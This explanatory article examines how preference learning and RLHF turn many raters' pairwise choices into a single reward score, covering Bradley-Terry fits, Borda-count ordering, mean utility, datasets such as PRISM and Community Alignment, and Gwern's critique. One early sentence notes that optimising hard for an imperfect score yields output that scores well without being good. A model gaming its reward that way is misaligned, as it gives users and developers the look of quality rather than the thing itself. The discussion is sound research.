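# Does preference learning capture only an average rater? Testing models of individual judgement against human consistency

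## How does preference learning turn many people's choices into one score?

Preference learning trains an AI system on people's judgements about which of its outputs are better. Developers use it where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer. For example, no program can check whether one poem is better than another, but people can usually say which they like more, even if they could not write either. Preference learning converts many such choices into a numerical score that a system can then be trained to raise. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where reinforcement learning means training a system by trial and error to earn a higher reward. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) points out that ChatGPT and Claude both depend on RLHF.

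### From a choice to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, which continues a text, into InstructGPT, which does what a user asks. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters. (A rater here is a person, or an account presented as a person, who judges AI outputs. Papers also say "labeler" or "annotator".) Most of the prompts were requests that customers had typed into an OpenAI web page. For each prompt, a language model wrote four to nine responses, and a rater ranked them. A ranking implies a winner in every pair, so four responses yield six pairwise comparisons and nine yield 36.

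OpenAI then trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. To build it, OpenAI removed the final layer of a language model, which chooses the next word, and trained the rest to give higher numbers to the responses raters had chosen than to the ones they had not. The language model being trained then answered prompts, the reward model scored the answers without further input from raters, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because optimising hard for an imperfect score tends to produce text that scores well without being good.

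During that last stage the score stands in for the raters, so anything about them that it leaves out is also missing from the training. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on chosen and rejected responses, but they use the same kind of data.

Interfaces for collecting preferences vary more than the training does. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on RLHF, shows thumbs-up buttons, side-by-side tests inside ChatGPT, and a public site where visitors can declare a tie. Interfaces for image models usually show several pictures and ask the user to pick a favourite. But Lambert says almost everyone reduces rankings to pairs of "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

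### The formula, and what it has no place for

The step from pairs to scores rests on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model makes the probability that a rater prefers the first response a logistic function of the difference between two scores:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

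The logistic function is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. Scores of 2 and 1 give 73%, as do scores of 102 and 101, because only the difference between the scores matters.

Nobody knows the scores in advance, so training has to find them. It does so by minimising a loss, which for each comparison is

loss = −log P(the choice the rater made)

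With scores of 2 and 1, a rater who picks the first response adds about 0.31 to the loss, and a rater who picks the second adds about 1.31. After each comparison, the training step widens the gap between the scores if the rater picked the first response and narrows it if they picked the second. The size of the change is proportional to the probability the formula gave to the other choice. Suppose 100 raters judge this pair, and 73 pick the first response. The total widening is then proportional to 73 × 0.27, and the total narrowing to 27 × 0.73. These are equal, so the scores stay the same overall. A real reward model is rarely trained on the same pair a hundred times, but much the same balancing happens across similar prompts and responses.

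The formula includes a prompt and two responses but has no term for the rater, so it gives the same result for very different groups of people who produce the same 73 to 27 split. Perhaps 73 of the raters would choose the first response every time and 27 would choose the second every time. Or perhaps each of the 100 raters would choose the first response 73% of the time. The fitted gap is one point in both cases. But a model given each rater's identity could predict every choice in the first group, while in the second group that information would not improve its predictions.

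Lambert writes that the single score reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste, as well as the rater's psychology and culture and the interface used to collect the choice. Lambert and colleagues were earlier concerned that such aggregate data makes it unclear whose values the model encodes.

### What a dataset must keep

Often nobody kept the records a developer would need to tell those two groups of raters apart. Ouyang and colleagues say that most of their comparisons had only one judge, "for cost reasons". With one label per pair, a pair that everyone would judge alike looks the same as one that divides people evenly. They acknowledge that more labels would have helped to show where their contractors disagreed, and so where a single model was unlikely to suit all of them.

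Dropping the raters' identities loses different information. Ten anonymous labels on one pair still show how evenly the raters split, but not whether someone in the minority was also in the minority on the next pair. Without linking each rater's choices across pairs, researchers cannot model an individual rater or even tell whether that rater has consistent preferences.

Raters' choices also depend on their instructions. OpenAI asked its contractors to infer what the writer of the prompt wanted, gave them detailed written guidance, and selected them partly on how often they agreed with the researchers. Choices made under those conditions are judgements about somebody else's wishes, so they are poor evidence of the rater's own preferences.

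Two public datasets avoid most of these problems. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through the crowdwork site Prolific in late 2023. All of them filled in a survey about their background and values, and 1,396 then had a total of 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. A pseudonymous ID links each rating to the participant's survey answers. The researchers gave no guidelines on what a good response looks like. They asked each participant for six conversations: two on anything, two on something important to them, and two on something controversial.

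A PRISM participant writes the opening prompt and sees up to four responses from different models. The participant rates each response by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software records as a number from 1 to 100 without displaying it. The top-rated model then continues the conversation, offering two responses per turn. PRISM's pairwise comparisons therefore come from ratings, and anyone who uses them must decide how to interpret a small gap between two ratings. Kirk and colleagues treated gaps of up to five points as ties when they ranked the models. They also acknowledge that the slider adds some noise to each person's answers, because placing a response on a scale takes more effort than picking a winner.

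PRISM participants write their own prompts, so two people almost never judge the same pair of responses. Kirk and colleagues did find clusters of near-identical prompts, such as one in which seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. In these clusters, preferences still differed from person to person. This suggests that raters disagree, but the models wrote new responses for each participant, so the raters were not judging the same text.

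*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a Meta dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Raters were told to rely "solely on your own opinion and personal preferences", and in each turn of a conversation they picked a favourite from four responses. The median rater completed 26 conversations and 67 comparisons, which suggests that the dataset counts each choice among four as one comparison. Each choice gives three pairs, the favourite against each of the others, but does not show how the rater would order the other three responses.

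Some conversations open with a prompt the researchers prepared. For 2,582 of these prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of responses. Raters write every later prompt themselves, so their judgements overlap only on opening turns.

Zhang and colleagues also changed how they generated the responses. Developers ordinarily draw several responses from a model independently, and these tend to resemble one another. If two responses share the same outlook, choosing between them cannot reveal that raters have different outlooks. In a separate survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries, the researchers found wide differences in the values people wanted responses to reflect, while the English responses of 21 language models matched only 41% of those preferences. For Community Alignment, they therefore told one model to write several responses at once that "represent diverse values",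 and in opening turns added one ordinary response to the set. This makes differences between raters easier to see, but it probably also makes them look larger than they would on everyday chatbot output, which matters when comparing results across datasets.

Zhang and colleagues set the two datasets beside HH, an older collection from the AI company Anthropic whose raters judged helpfulness and harmlessness:

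| | Anthropic HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Separate labels for each rater | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

Nineteen comparisons are not many for learning a person's taste, and 67 is better but still limited. Neither dataset's published collection procedure includes asking a rater to judge the same comparison twice.

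### The basic measures

A standard reward model is a population model, which gives an output the same score whichever rater is judging. An individual model's predictions depend on the rater, so r(x, y) becomes r_u(x, y), where u is the rater. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) describes an individual model that computes a handful of basic scores for each response and combines them using weights. Each rater's weights are the sum of a part shared by all raters and a personal deviation. Setting every deviation to zero leaves a population model, so the difference in accuracy between the two versions measures how much the personal part contributed.

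Accuracy here means held-out accuracy, the share of comparisons kept out of training that a model predicts correctly. Random guessing between two responses gives 50%. Several pairs can come from one ranking or one choice among four responses. If some of those pairs are used for training and others for testing, the training data contain part of the answer, which can inflate accuracy. Eldagla and colleagues guard against this in their main experiments by holding out whole conversation turns.

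To test whether population models generalise to new raters, Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the group left out. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by raters in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by unfamiliar raters. The small drop suggests that most of what the models had learned was common to these raters. It does not show how much personal taste there was to learn, because a population model cannot represent it.

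Between-rater agreement is how often two raters give the same answer to the same comparison. OpenAI's training raters agreed 72.6% of the time. A second group, which had not gone through the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening does not seem to have produced the agreement. Agreement rates also depend on the number of options. In the earlier *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), raters chose among four samples, so chance agreement was 25%. The researchers matched their hired raters' choices 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another.

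The noise ceiling is the highest accuracy any predictor could reach, given that raters' own answers vary. It is a different quantity from how often two people agree, so the closeness of OpenAI's 72.4% reward model accuracy to its 72.6% agreement between raters doesn't show that the model did as well as any model could.

To find out how much a rater's answers vary, a researcher has to repeat the same comparisons. Test-retest agreement is how often the rater gives the same answer the second time. If someone judges 100 pairs in March and again in April, and gives the same answer on 85, their test-retest agreement is 85%. Agreement between raters cannot replace this measure, because two raters may differ for several reasons. They may want different things, or one of them may have been tired, or may have found the responses nearly equal and would have answered the other way a week later. The 2019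 paper reports significant disagreement even between raters who understood the task similarly and were trying to be consistent. Only repeated questions can show how much of such disagreement would recur.

After a developer fits a single score to many people's choices, two questions remain. The first is what the score represents when those people disagree. The second is how much a separate model of each rater could improve on the single score in predicting that rater's next choice, given that the rater might choose differently if asked the same question again.

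## Whose preferences does the score represent when raters disagree?

When raters disagree, a reward model fitted with Bradley-Terry does not reliably learn what the average person prefers, although people often describe it that way. This is true whether "average" means the response most raters would choose, the response with the highest mean value across raters, or the response a typical rater would choose. These are the same response if everyone agrees, but can differ otherwise.

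### The score follows a voting rule

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the fitted scores put responses in the same order as their Borda counts. A response's Borda count is the average chance that a rater prefers it to another response in the set. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate a point each time a voter ranks a rival below them.

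The theorem assumes a finite set of responses, unlimited comparisons, and pairs drawn uniformly at random. It also assumes that any response can receive any score, subject only to a small penalty on large scores. The penalty keeps scores finite when all raters prefer the same response.

The proof extends the balance that training reaches on a single pair, as with the 73 to 27 split. With more than two responses, the model may be unable to match every split, but the totals still balance. For each response a, the number of wins the model predicts must equal the number the response actually had:

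Σ_c σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ_c p(a, c)

Here σ is the logistic function and p(a, c) is the share of raters who choose a over c. The sums run over all responses c, including a itself, which adds one half to each side. The right-hand side is the Borda count of a multiplied by the number of responses. The left-hand side rises with r(a) and is the same function of the score for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. The penalty adds another term that rises with r(a), so the order stays the same.

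Siththaranjan and colleagues treat the rater's identity as one kind of "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model. The rater's mood and the day of the week also count as hidden context, so the score averages over changes in one person's answers as well as differences between people.

Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Everyone always chooses according to their ranking. A beats each rival 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6 (leaving out the half win against itself, which does not affect the order). B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its count is 0.7. C's count is 0.2. B wins, although a majority prefers A to B and ranks A first. Solving the balance equations gives scores of about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C, which imply these predictions:

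| Comparison | Raters who choose the first | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The model cannot match all three splits. To match the first and third, it would have to score A above B and B far above C, which would put A even further above C. But 40% of raters prefer C to A, which is too many for a gap that large. The fitted model therefore scores B above A, even though most raters prefer A to B.

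The reversal also lowers accuracy. If the three pairs come up equally often, picking the higher-scored response predicts 67% of choices. The order A, B, C would predict 73%, and a model given each rater's group would predict all of them. So when an individual model beats a fitted population model, part of the gain may come from the population model's poor ordering. A better single order could produce that part of the gain without any information about individual raters.

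*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar example with five people choosing colours. Red beats blue on Borda count, although three of the five put blue first. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that Borda count can reward people for misreporting their preferences. In the 60–40 example, if the larger group claimed to rank the responses A, C, B, B's count would fall to 0.4 and A would win.

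A response can also win without being anyone's favourite. Suppose half the raters rank four responses A, B, D, C and half rank them C, B, D, A. A and C each have a Borda count of 0.5, D has 0.33, and B wins with 0.67. Raters split evenly between B and A, and between B and C. B leads only because everyone ranks D just below it, and without D the other three would tie.

### Do trained reward models behave this way?

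Reward models have to score responses they have never seen, so they cannot give each response whatever score fits best. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) points out that standard voting theory does not consider this kind of generalisation. Having to generalise can make the results worse. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies scores that are weighted sums of fixed features, and finds that fitting them can violate majority preferences even when every pair is compared equally often. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an example with six candidates where the fit reverses a preference that every voter shares, which Borda count never does. Large reward models usually learn their features during training, so these results apply to them less directly.

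Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested reward models built on Llama 2, a language model from Meta. They used Anthropic's HH data, in which some raters were told to choose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. Because the prompts revealed which instruction applied, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction. They then gave each reward model pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

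The model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful response higher for 3.7% of prompts. The model trained only on helpfulness labels did so for 52.4%, and the one trained on both for 25.1%. Mixing the two standards therefore produced a score that followed neither, but many ways of averaging would give a result in between, so this does not show that the scores followed Borda count in particular. A small simulation in the same paper tests that more directly, and its learned scores closely matched the Borda counts.

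The researchers also trained models that output a spread of possible scores for each response. On the mixed data, the prompt and response explained 53% of the variation in these scores, compared with 89% on helpfulness labels alone and 77% on harmlessness labels alone. This method can therefore flag hidden disagreement in anonymous data, but it cannot show which raters disagree or whether they would disagree again.

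### What the fit recovers when the formula is wrong

The Bradley-Terry formula requires odds to multiply across comparisons. If the odds of A beating B are 2 to 1, and the odds of B beating C are 3 to 1, then the odds of A beating C must be 6 to 1. Groups of raters often break this rule even if each member follows it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that one Bradley-Terry model cannot in general represent a mixture of several.

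In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out what happens then, starting from the actual split on every pair and making no assumption about where it came from. Fitting gives the set of percentages closest to the actual splits, out of all the sets the formula can produce. Closeness here means low Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the extra loss from predicting with one set of probabilities when another is true. The fit recovers the splits exactly if they obey the odds rule, and otherwise gives an approximation, like the right-hand column of the table above.

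Pairs that appear more often in the dataset have more weight in this approximation, so the result depends on which responses the developer chose to compare. In the 60–40 example, if A and B are equally common, A comes first when C makes up less than one fifth of the responses drawn for comparison, and B comes first when C makes up more. In a more sensitive example from Shirali and colleagues, with two equally large groups of raters, raising one response's share from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. More data would not help, because the raters' opinions are the same in both cases.

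Sometimes the closest approximation contains no information. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A, which is known as a Condorcet cycle. Every response has a Borda count of 0.5, so all the scores are equal and the model predicts 50% for every pair, even though each rater is perfectly consistent.

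*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses a cycle like this to separate two reasons why a reward model may fit badly. The model may treat different responses as the same, or raters may disagree in a way that no single score can express. A model that makes finer distinctions between responses reduces the first problem but can expose more of the second, so using a bigger language model does not resolve a cycle.

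### Strong and weak preferences

Many economists would say that the score should represent mean utility, where utility is a number for how much a person values something. A strong preference would then count for more than a weak one. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows how far the standard fit can depart from mean utility.

Suppose 70% of raters slightly prefer response X to response Y, with a gap of 1 between their personal scores, and 30% strongly prefer Y, with a gap of 10. The mean utility of X is then 2.3 lower than that of Y (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3). Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the larger group picks X 73% of the time and the smaller group almost never does. X therefore wins about 51% of comparisons, and a model fitted to all of them scores X about 0.05 higher than Y. Strengthening the minority's preference would barely change these scores, because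 they already choose Y nearly every time.

Aouad and colleagues also calculate how much weight each rater gets. They assume that utilities are weighted sums of a response's features, and that the differences between paired responses follow a normal distribution. The fit recovers a weighted average of the raters' tastes, with more weight on raters whose choices are less predictable. They say that the most decided raters are ignored. That seems too strong, since under the same assumptions a rater's influence levels off as their preferences get stronger, rather than falling to zero.

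In these calculations, the strength of a preference means its consistency. A rater with a utility gap of 10 would give the same answer almost every time, but might not care much about it. Someone might always choose British spelling, for example, and hardly mind getting American. So even a perfect estimate of mean utility in this sense might not measure how much the outcomes matter to people.

In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback mostly from high-income students, who would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms a few. The researchers also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so giving strong preferences less weight is not always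 a fault.

The fitted order can differ from the order by mean utility even when the majority preference matches mean utility on every pair. In a case constructed by Siththaranjan and colleagues, three responses have mean utilities of 6, 2.8 and 2, and a majority prefers the response with the higher mean utility in each pair. Their Borda counts are 0.57, 0.60 and 0.33 respectively, so the fitted order puts the second response first.

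Some of these reversals are very narrow. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally large groups of people judging summaries. One strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries have the higher mean utility, but medium ones have the higher Borda count, which they call "mediocrity promotion". In their example, though, a medium summary wins 50.3% of comparisons and a short or long one wins 49.8%, so it would take a lot of data to detect the difference.

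The sign estimator, a proposed remedy, replaces the usual loss with a count of the comparisons that the scores put in the wrong order. Aouad and colleagues prove that this recovers the order of mean utility if raters' utilities are spread symmetrically around the mean, because the majority's choice in each pair then also has the higher mean utility. But the 70–30 population is not symmetric. A narrow majority of its choices go to X, so the sign estimator would also rank X higher. The method is therefore least reliable when a minority has unusually strong preferences, which is also when the standard fit does worst.

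The researchers tested the method on 200 simulated people. They gave GPT-4o-mini real people's survey answers and asked it how likely each person was to prefer one response over another. The standard fit disagreed with mean utility on about 13% of pairs, and the sign estimator on fewer than 8%. The problem may therefore be smaller on ordinary requests than the worked examples suggest, although simulated people may differ from each other less than real people do.

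### Why an average requires rater information

Shirali and colleagues start with the more basic problem of how to combine different raters' scores. A rater's choices depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 100 to all of one rater's scores would not change that rater's choices. But it could change the result of a rule such as "maximise the score of the least satisfied rater". The researchers prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the raters' scores avoid this problem. They recommend weighting all raters equally, which gives the average score.

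They then prove that nobody can learn the order of average rewards from anonymous comparisons. In the 70–30 population, X wins 51.2% of its comparisons even though Y has the higher average reward. X would also win 51.2% if every rater preferred it by the same gap of 0.05, but then X would have the higher average. The data look the same in both cases, so no method could determine which response to choose, however many raters there were.

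Asking the same people again would help distinguish these populations. A rater who judged the pair twice would give the same answer about 50% of the time in the population where everyone has the same tiny preference, and about 72% of the time in the 70–30 population. These figures assume that the random part of each answer is independent of the last. Test-retest agreement therefore matters even to a developer who wants a fair average rather than personalisation.

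Shirali and colleagues study how much information about raters is needed to handle their disagreement in direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model. With two comparisons from each rater, a developer can estimate how much preferences vary between raters and partly correct the result. If every type of rater judges every comparison, the developer can recover the correct answer given enough data. But that method uses only the comparisons on which all the types agree, and Shirali and colleagues prove that no direct method can use the rest and still be sure of reaching the correct answer. To use all the data, a developer would have to train individual reward models and average them, which requires more training and storage.

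Knowing who the raters are does not guarantee a better estimate of their mean utility. Aouad and colleagues tried an algorithm that sorts raters into groups and fits a score to each group. Two groups gave a better estimate than the standard fit, but three or five made it worse again. One likely reason is that each group had less data to learn from. The sign estimator did better than all of these without using rater identities.

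### When one label per pair restores the majority

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) defend the standard method in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. They ask why it works well in practice if it violates so many principles of voting theory. Their answer involves the Condorcet winner, the response that beats every other response by majority vote, which is A in the 60–40 example. A Condorcet winner may not exist, but *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that this happens only when the preferences contain a cycle.

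Xiao and colleagues prove that if exactly one rater labels each pair of responses, the fit always puts the Condorcet winner first. If the majority preferences form a complete order, the fit recovers that order too. With one label per pair, every recorded split is 100 to 0, so the Borda count measures how many pairs a response won, and a response that won all its pairs must come first.

Some real datasets come close to this condition, including OpenAI's, where most rankings came from a single contractor. Community Alignment does not meet it, because some of its prompts had many raters and because raters picked only a favourite, which leaves some pairs unlabelled.

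But the "majority" in this theorem is a majority of the recorded labels, and there is only one label per pair. Suppose a different rater, drawn at random from the 60–40 population, labels each of the three pairs. A wins both its comparisons 36% of the time and B wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time. In the remaining 24%, the labels form a cycle and all three responses tie. If a single rater labels all three pairs, A comes first 60% of the time, because 60% of raters rank it first. The theorem holds in all these cases, even though A, the response most people prefer, often loses.

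A reward model also learns from many prompts at once. If thousands of prompts divide raters in roughly the same way, and the model scores them similarly, it is in effect learning from a 60–40 split again. B would then tend to get the higher score, even though each pair had only one label. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that trained reward models follow the majority of people.

Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with the majority "largely incidental", because it depends on developers not paying for a second label. For datasets with several labels per pair, they suggest taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting. This ranks responses by how many others they beat (the Copeland rule in voting theory) and puts A first in the 60–40 example. But it treats a 51–49 split the same as a unanimous vote, so it discards even more information about the minority than the standard fit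 does.

### Which senses of "average" hold

The score is an average in one sense. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda count is its average percentile in the raters' rankings. In the 60–40 example, A is first for 60% of raters and last for 40%, while B is first for some and second for the rest, so B has the better average position. This average depends on which responses are in the dataset, so it can change when the developer adds or removes one.

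If the pooled choices obey the odds rule, the higher-scored response in each pair is the one most raters choose, so the score represents the majority. The idea that it represents a typical person has much less support. In the 60–40 example, the fitted order is B, A, C, and no rater has that ranking.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank responses correctly by mean utility if raters' departures from the mean behave like random noise that has the same distribution for every response and is independent across responses. But a rater with a lasting dislike of long answers will consistently undervalue them relative to the mean, so that rater's departures are not independent. An individual model would need this kind of regularity to predict a rater's choices on new responses. The standard fit is therefore safest as an estimate of mean utility when raters have little personal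 taste for an individual model to learn.

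## Can a score fitted to everyone suit no one?

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about AI and statistics, argues that people's tastes differ a great deal and that preference learning discards the differences. He made this argument in the comments on the LessWrong forum post *Ideas for benchmarking LLM creativity*. Another commenter had suggested improving AI-written fiction and poetry the way developers already improve AI images, by collecting human ratings, fitting an "aesthetic quality" score to them, and training the generator to produce work that scores highly. For literature, the commenter wanted ratings from a cross-section of people with good taste, such as professional editors. They also said that a well-trained image score comes close to most human judgements.

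Gwern answered that "preference learning involves almost no learning of preferences", and that a suit cut to fit everybody may fit nobody. He thinks a better panel of raters would not help, because there is no single quality for it to find. Replacing a crowd with editors only replaces one average with another, unless the only rater is the user.

The commenter had already conceded that training towards a single aesthetic "probably shouldn't be taken too far", since people differ on the finer details. As a remedy, the commenter proposed training on literary works with reviews attached, so that users could ask for a particular style. Gwern replied that this would work only if the model indirectly learned individual reviewers' tastes, so a developer might as well model individuals directly.

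Gwern overstates some of this. OpenAI's reward models correctly predicted nearly 70% of choices by raters they had never seen, so the models had learned some preferences that those people shared with other raters. The choice of panel also matters to a user whose taste is closer to one panel's average than to another's.

His question about the size of the problem is harder to dismiss. He asked the developer of a major new image generator how much of the variation in ratings came from differences between people. The developer did not know, and seemed never to have wondered how well a model could perform without personalisation. A senior person at a language-model company gave much the same answer the next night. Two private conversations with unnamed people are weak evidence about the industry.

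The ceiling Gwern asked about is the accuracy of the best possible population model, which is 73% on a pair that splits raters 73 to 27. A developer could estimate this ceiling by having many people judge the same pairs, but measuring how much an individual model could add would also require people to judge the same pair more than once. By February 2026, nobody in the thread had proposed collecting these repeated judgements or answered Gwern's argument about preference learning. The later comments are mostly about whether text compression can measure novelty.

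### Does stronger optimisation make the mismatch worse?

Gwern thinks a shared score is especially harmful when developers use it to find the kind of output that turns up once in 10,000 tries. He argues that even when two measures usually agree, the item that is highest on one is often not the highest on the other. A simple model shows how much harm this might do.

Suppose each of 10,000 poems has a shared score, and a personal score that measures how much one reader likes it. Both scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.7, a figure chosen only for illustration. A poem with a shared score of s then has an expected personal score of 0.7 × s. The highest shared score is 3.85 on average, so the reader's expected personal score for that poem is about 2.70. Choosing by personal score would give the reader 3.85 on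 average.

| Poems in the pool | Reader's score for the best poem by their own score | Reader's score for the best poem by the shared score | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.70 | 1.2 |

As Gwern says, the shortfall grows as the pool gets bigger, but the reader's gain grows too, and is always 70% of what their own score would have given them. A personal score of 2.70 beats 99.6% of the pool. Other readers with the same correlation would disagree about the winning poem, but about nine in ten would score it above 1.8, which beats 96% of the pool. Fewer than one in 10,000 would like it less than the average poem. In this model, the shared score still suits most readers, though it gives them something less than their favourite.

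The loss from using a shared score looks larger when measured by the number of poems searched. A reader choosing by their own score would need a pool of fewer than 200 poems to find one they liked as much as the shared score's pick from 10,000.

### What the stronger claim would need

A lower correlation could make the result much worse. If the shared score were the mean of many people's scores, a typical person's correlation with it would be the square root of the correlation between two typical people, so 0.7 implies that two readers' scores correlate at about 0.5. If they correlated at only 0.1, each would correlate with the mean at 0.32. The best of 10,000 would then have an expected personal score of about 1.2, which still beats almost nine tenths of the pool. A few readers' scores might correlate negatively with the mean, and harder selection would make the winner worse for them. This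 can't be true of everyone, because the mean is made from their scores. But the fitted score follows Borda count rather than the mean, so the real match could be worse than these figures.

Goree, Khoo and Crandall (2023), in *Correct for Whom*, tested how well a shared score predicts individual taste in photographs. They recruited 165 new people and showed each one 100 pairs of photographs from an existing dataset, in which each photograph had an average aesthetic rating. Participants said which photograph they enjoyed more, or that they could not choose. The existing ratings predicted between 29% and 58% of a person's answers, and did worse than random guessing for 12 people. The researchers also calculated new scores from the participants' choices, which correlated at only 0.27 with the old ones.

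Both results probably exaggerate the mismatch. Each accuracy figure comes from about 80 pairs, so sampling error could produce most of the range from 29% to 58%. Each photograph appeared in fewer than four comparisons on average, which makes the new scores noisy and lowers the correlation. The original raters also judged how "aesthetic" the photographs were, while the new ones judged how much they enjoyed them. Even if the correlation with one person's taste really were 0.27, the highest-scoring of 10,000 images would have an expected score 1.04 standard deviations above that person's average, higher than 85% of the pool.

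The claim that the result fits nobody is easier to defend if taste works like clothing size than if a reader's expected enjoyment rises steadily with the shared score, as in the poem model. A jacket sleeve can be too long or too short, and the best length depends on the wearer. Suppose a suit has 20 measurements that vary independently between people, and it fits only if every measurement is within one standard deviation of the wearer's own. A suit made to the average measurements would fit 68% of people if only one measurement mattered, but about one person in 2,000 if all 20 did.

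This matches Gwern's remark that the problem is worst for "high-dimensional things", meaning those that can vary in many ways at once. But the argument assumes that people have different ideal points and that missing the ideal in one respect spoils the whole, and he defends neither assumption. Without the second, the average suit is still a reasonable compromise. If misfit is the sum of the squared errors on each measurement, the average suit has half the expected misfit of a suit made for a random stranger. A shared score cannot improve on that compromise, however hard the developer optimises.

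Training may also push a system's outputs outside the range where the preference score is reliable. The poem model selects from a fixed pool, whereas reinforcement learning changes what the system produces. For example, if raters all prefer slightly brighter pictures, training might increase the brightness until most of them dislike the result. Personalisation alone would not fix this, because a model fitted to each rater could have the same error.

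### Image generators and the loss of variety

Users of image generators can see some of these effects. Midjourney, a commercial generator, lets users rate pictures and then adjusts its output to their taste. In a discussion of this feature, Gwern reports making 5,445 ratings in about a week. He says the personalised pictures were noticeably different and helped him avoid the usual "Midjourney look" of bright colours and a single figure in the centre, but he felt he gained little after about 400 ratings. Another user, who had ranked about 2,000 images, replied that the feature had captured some of their main tastes, including narrative detail. Both users knew the pictures were personalised, so neither report is a controlled test.

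Gwern attributes the small return to how Midjourney chooses pairs. The site might pair a swimsuit photograph with an abstract painting, and a person's choice between them reveals little about their reasons. He would compare pictures that differ only in style, and would choose pairs for which the model's predicted probabilities are close to even. If the model gives one picture a 95% chance of being chosen, the comparison provides less than 0.29 bits of information, while a comparison with even odds provides a full bit.

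He also admits that after many ratings he had to force himself not to pick the glossy but unoriginal picture. If someone who dislikes the average look still tends to click on it when tired, a model trained only on his clicks would learn that habit along with his considered taste.

In the same comment, Gwern says he wants a generator whose best picture out of 100 is outstanding, and does not need its typical picture to win most comparisons. Picking the best of a shortlist also removes most of the shortfall in the poem model. If the shared score cuts 10,000 poems to 100 and the reader picks a favourite, the reader's expected score is about 3.7, close to the 3.85 available from the whole pool. But the reader gains little from choosing if training on the shared score has made all 100 candidates nearly alike. A uniform style can also become tiresome even if each picture is good, and a model that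 values every output separately cannot represent this. Gwern's essay *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* makes a related complaint, that existing benchmarks assess outputs in isolation and so do not penalise sameness.

Some developers share part of this view. *The Rise of Opinionated Models* (2025) quotes the image company Krea, which argues that tuning on "global" preferences helps with things like anatomy and text rendering, which have a right answer, but works against good aesthetics. Krea helped to produce a model with a deliberately distinctive style. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, the announcement of its open version, the model did as well as a leading closed one in human preference tests. If so, its narrower style did not make it less popular on average. But an "opinionated" model still gives every user the same style. Krea says it is also researching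 models that learn each user's taste.

### Is disagreement a mistake?

How much this matters depends on why raters disagree. In his essay, Gwern says that researchers tend to dismiss disagreement as noise. His example is the paper that introduced direct preference optimisation, which found that people disagreed up to 35% of the time on simple summaries. He says the researchers took this as a reason to replace human judges with language models, instead of asking whether a single human preference existed at all.

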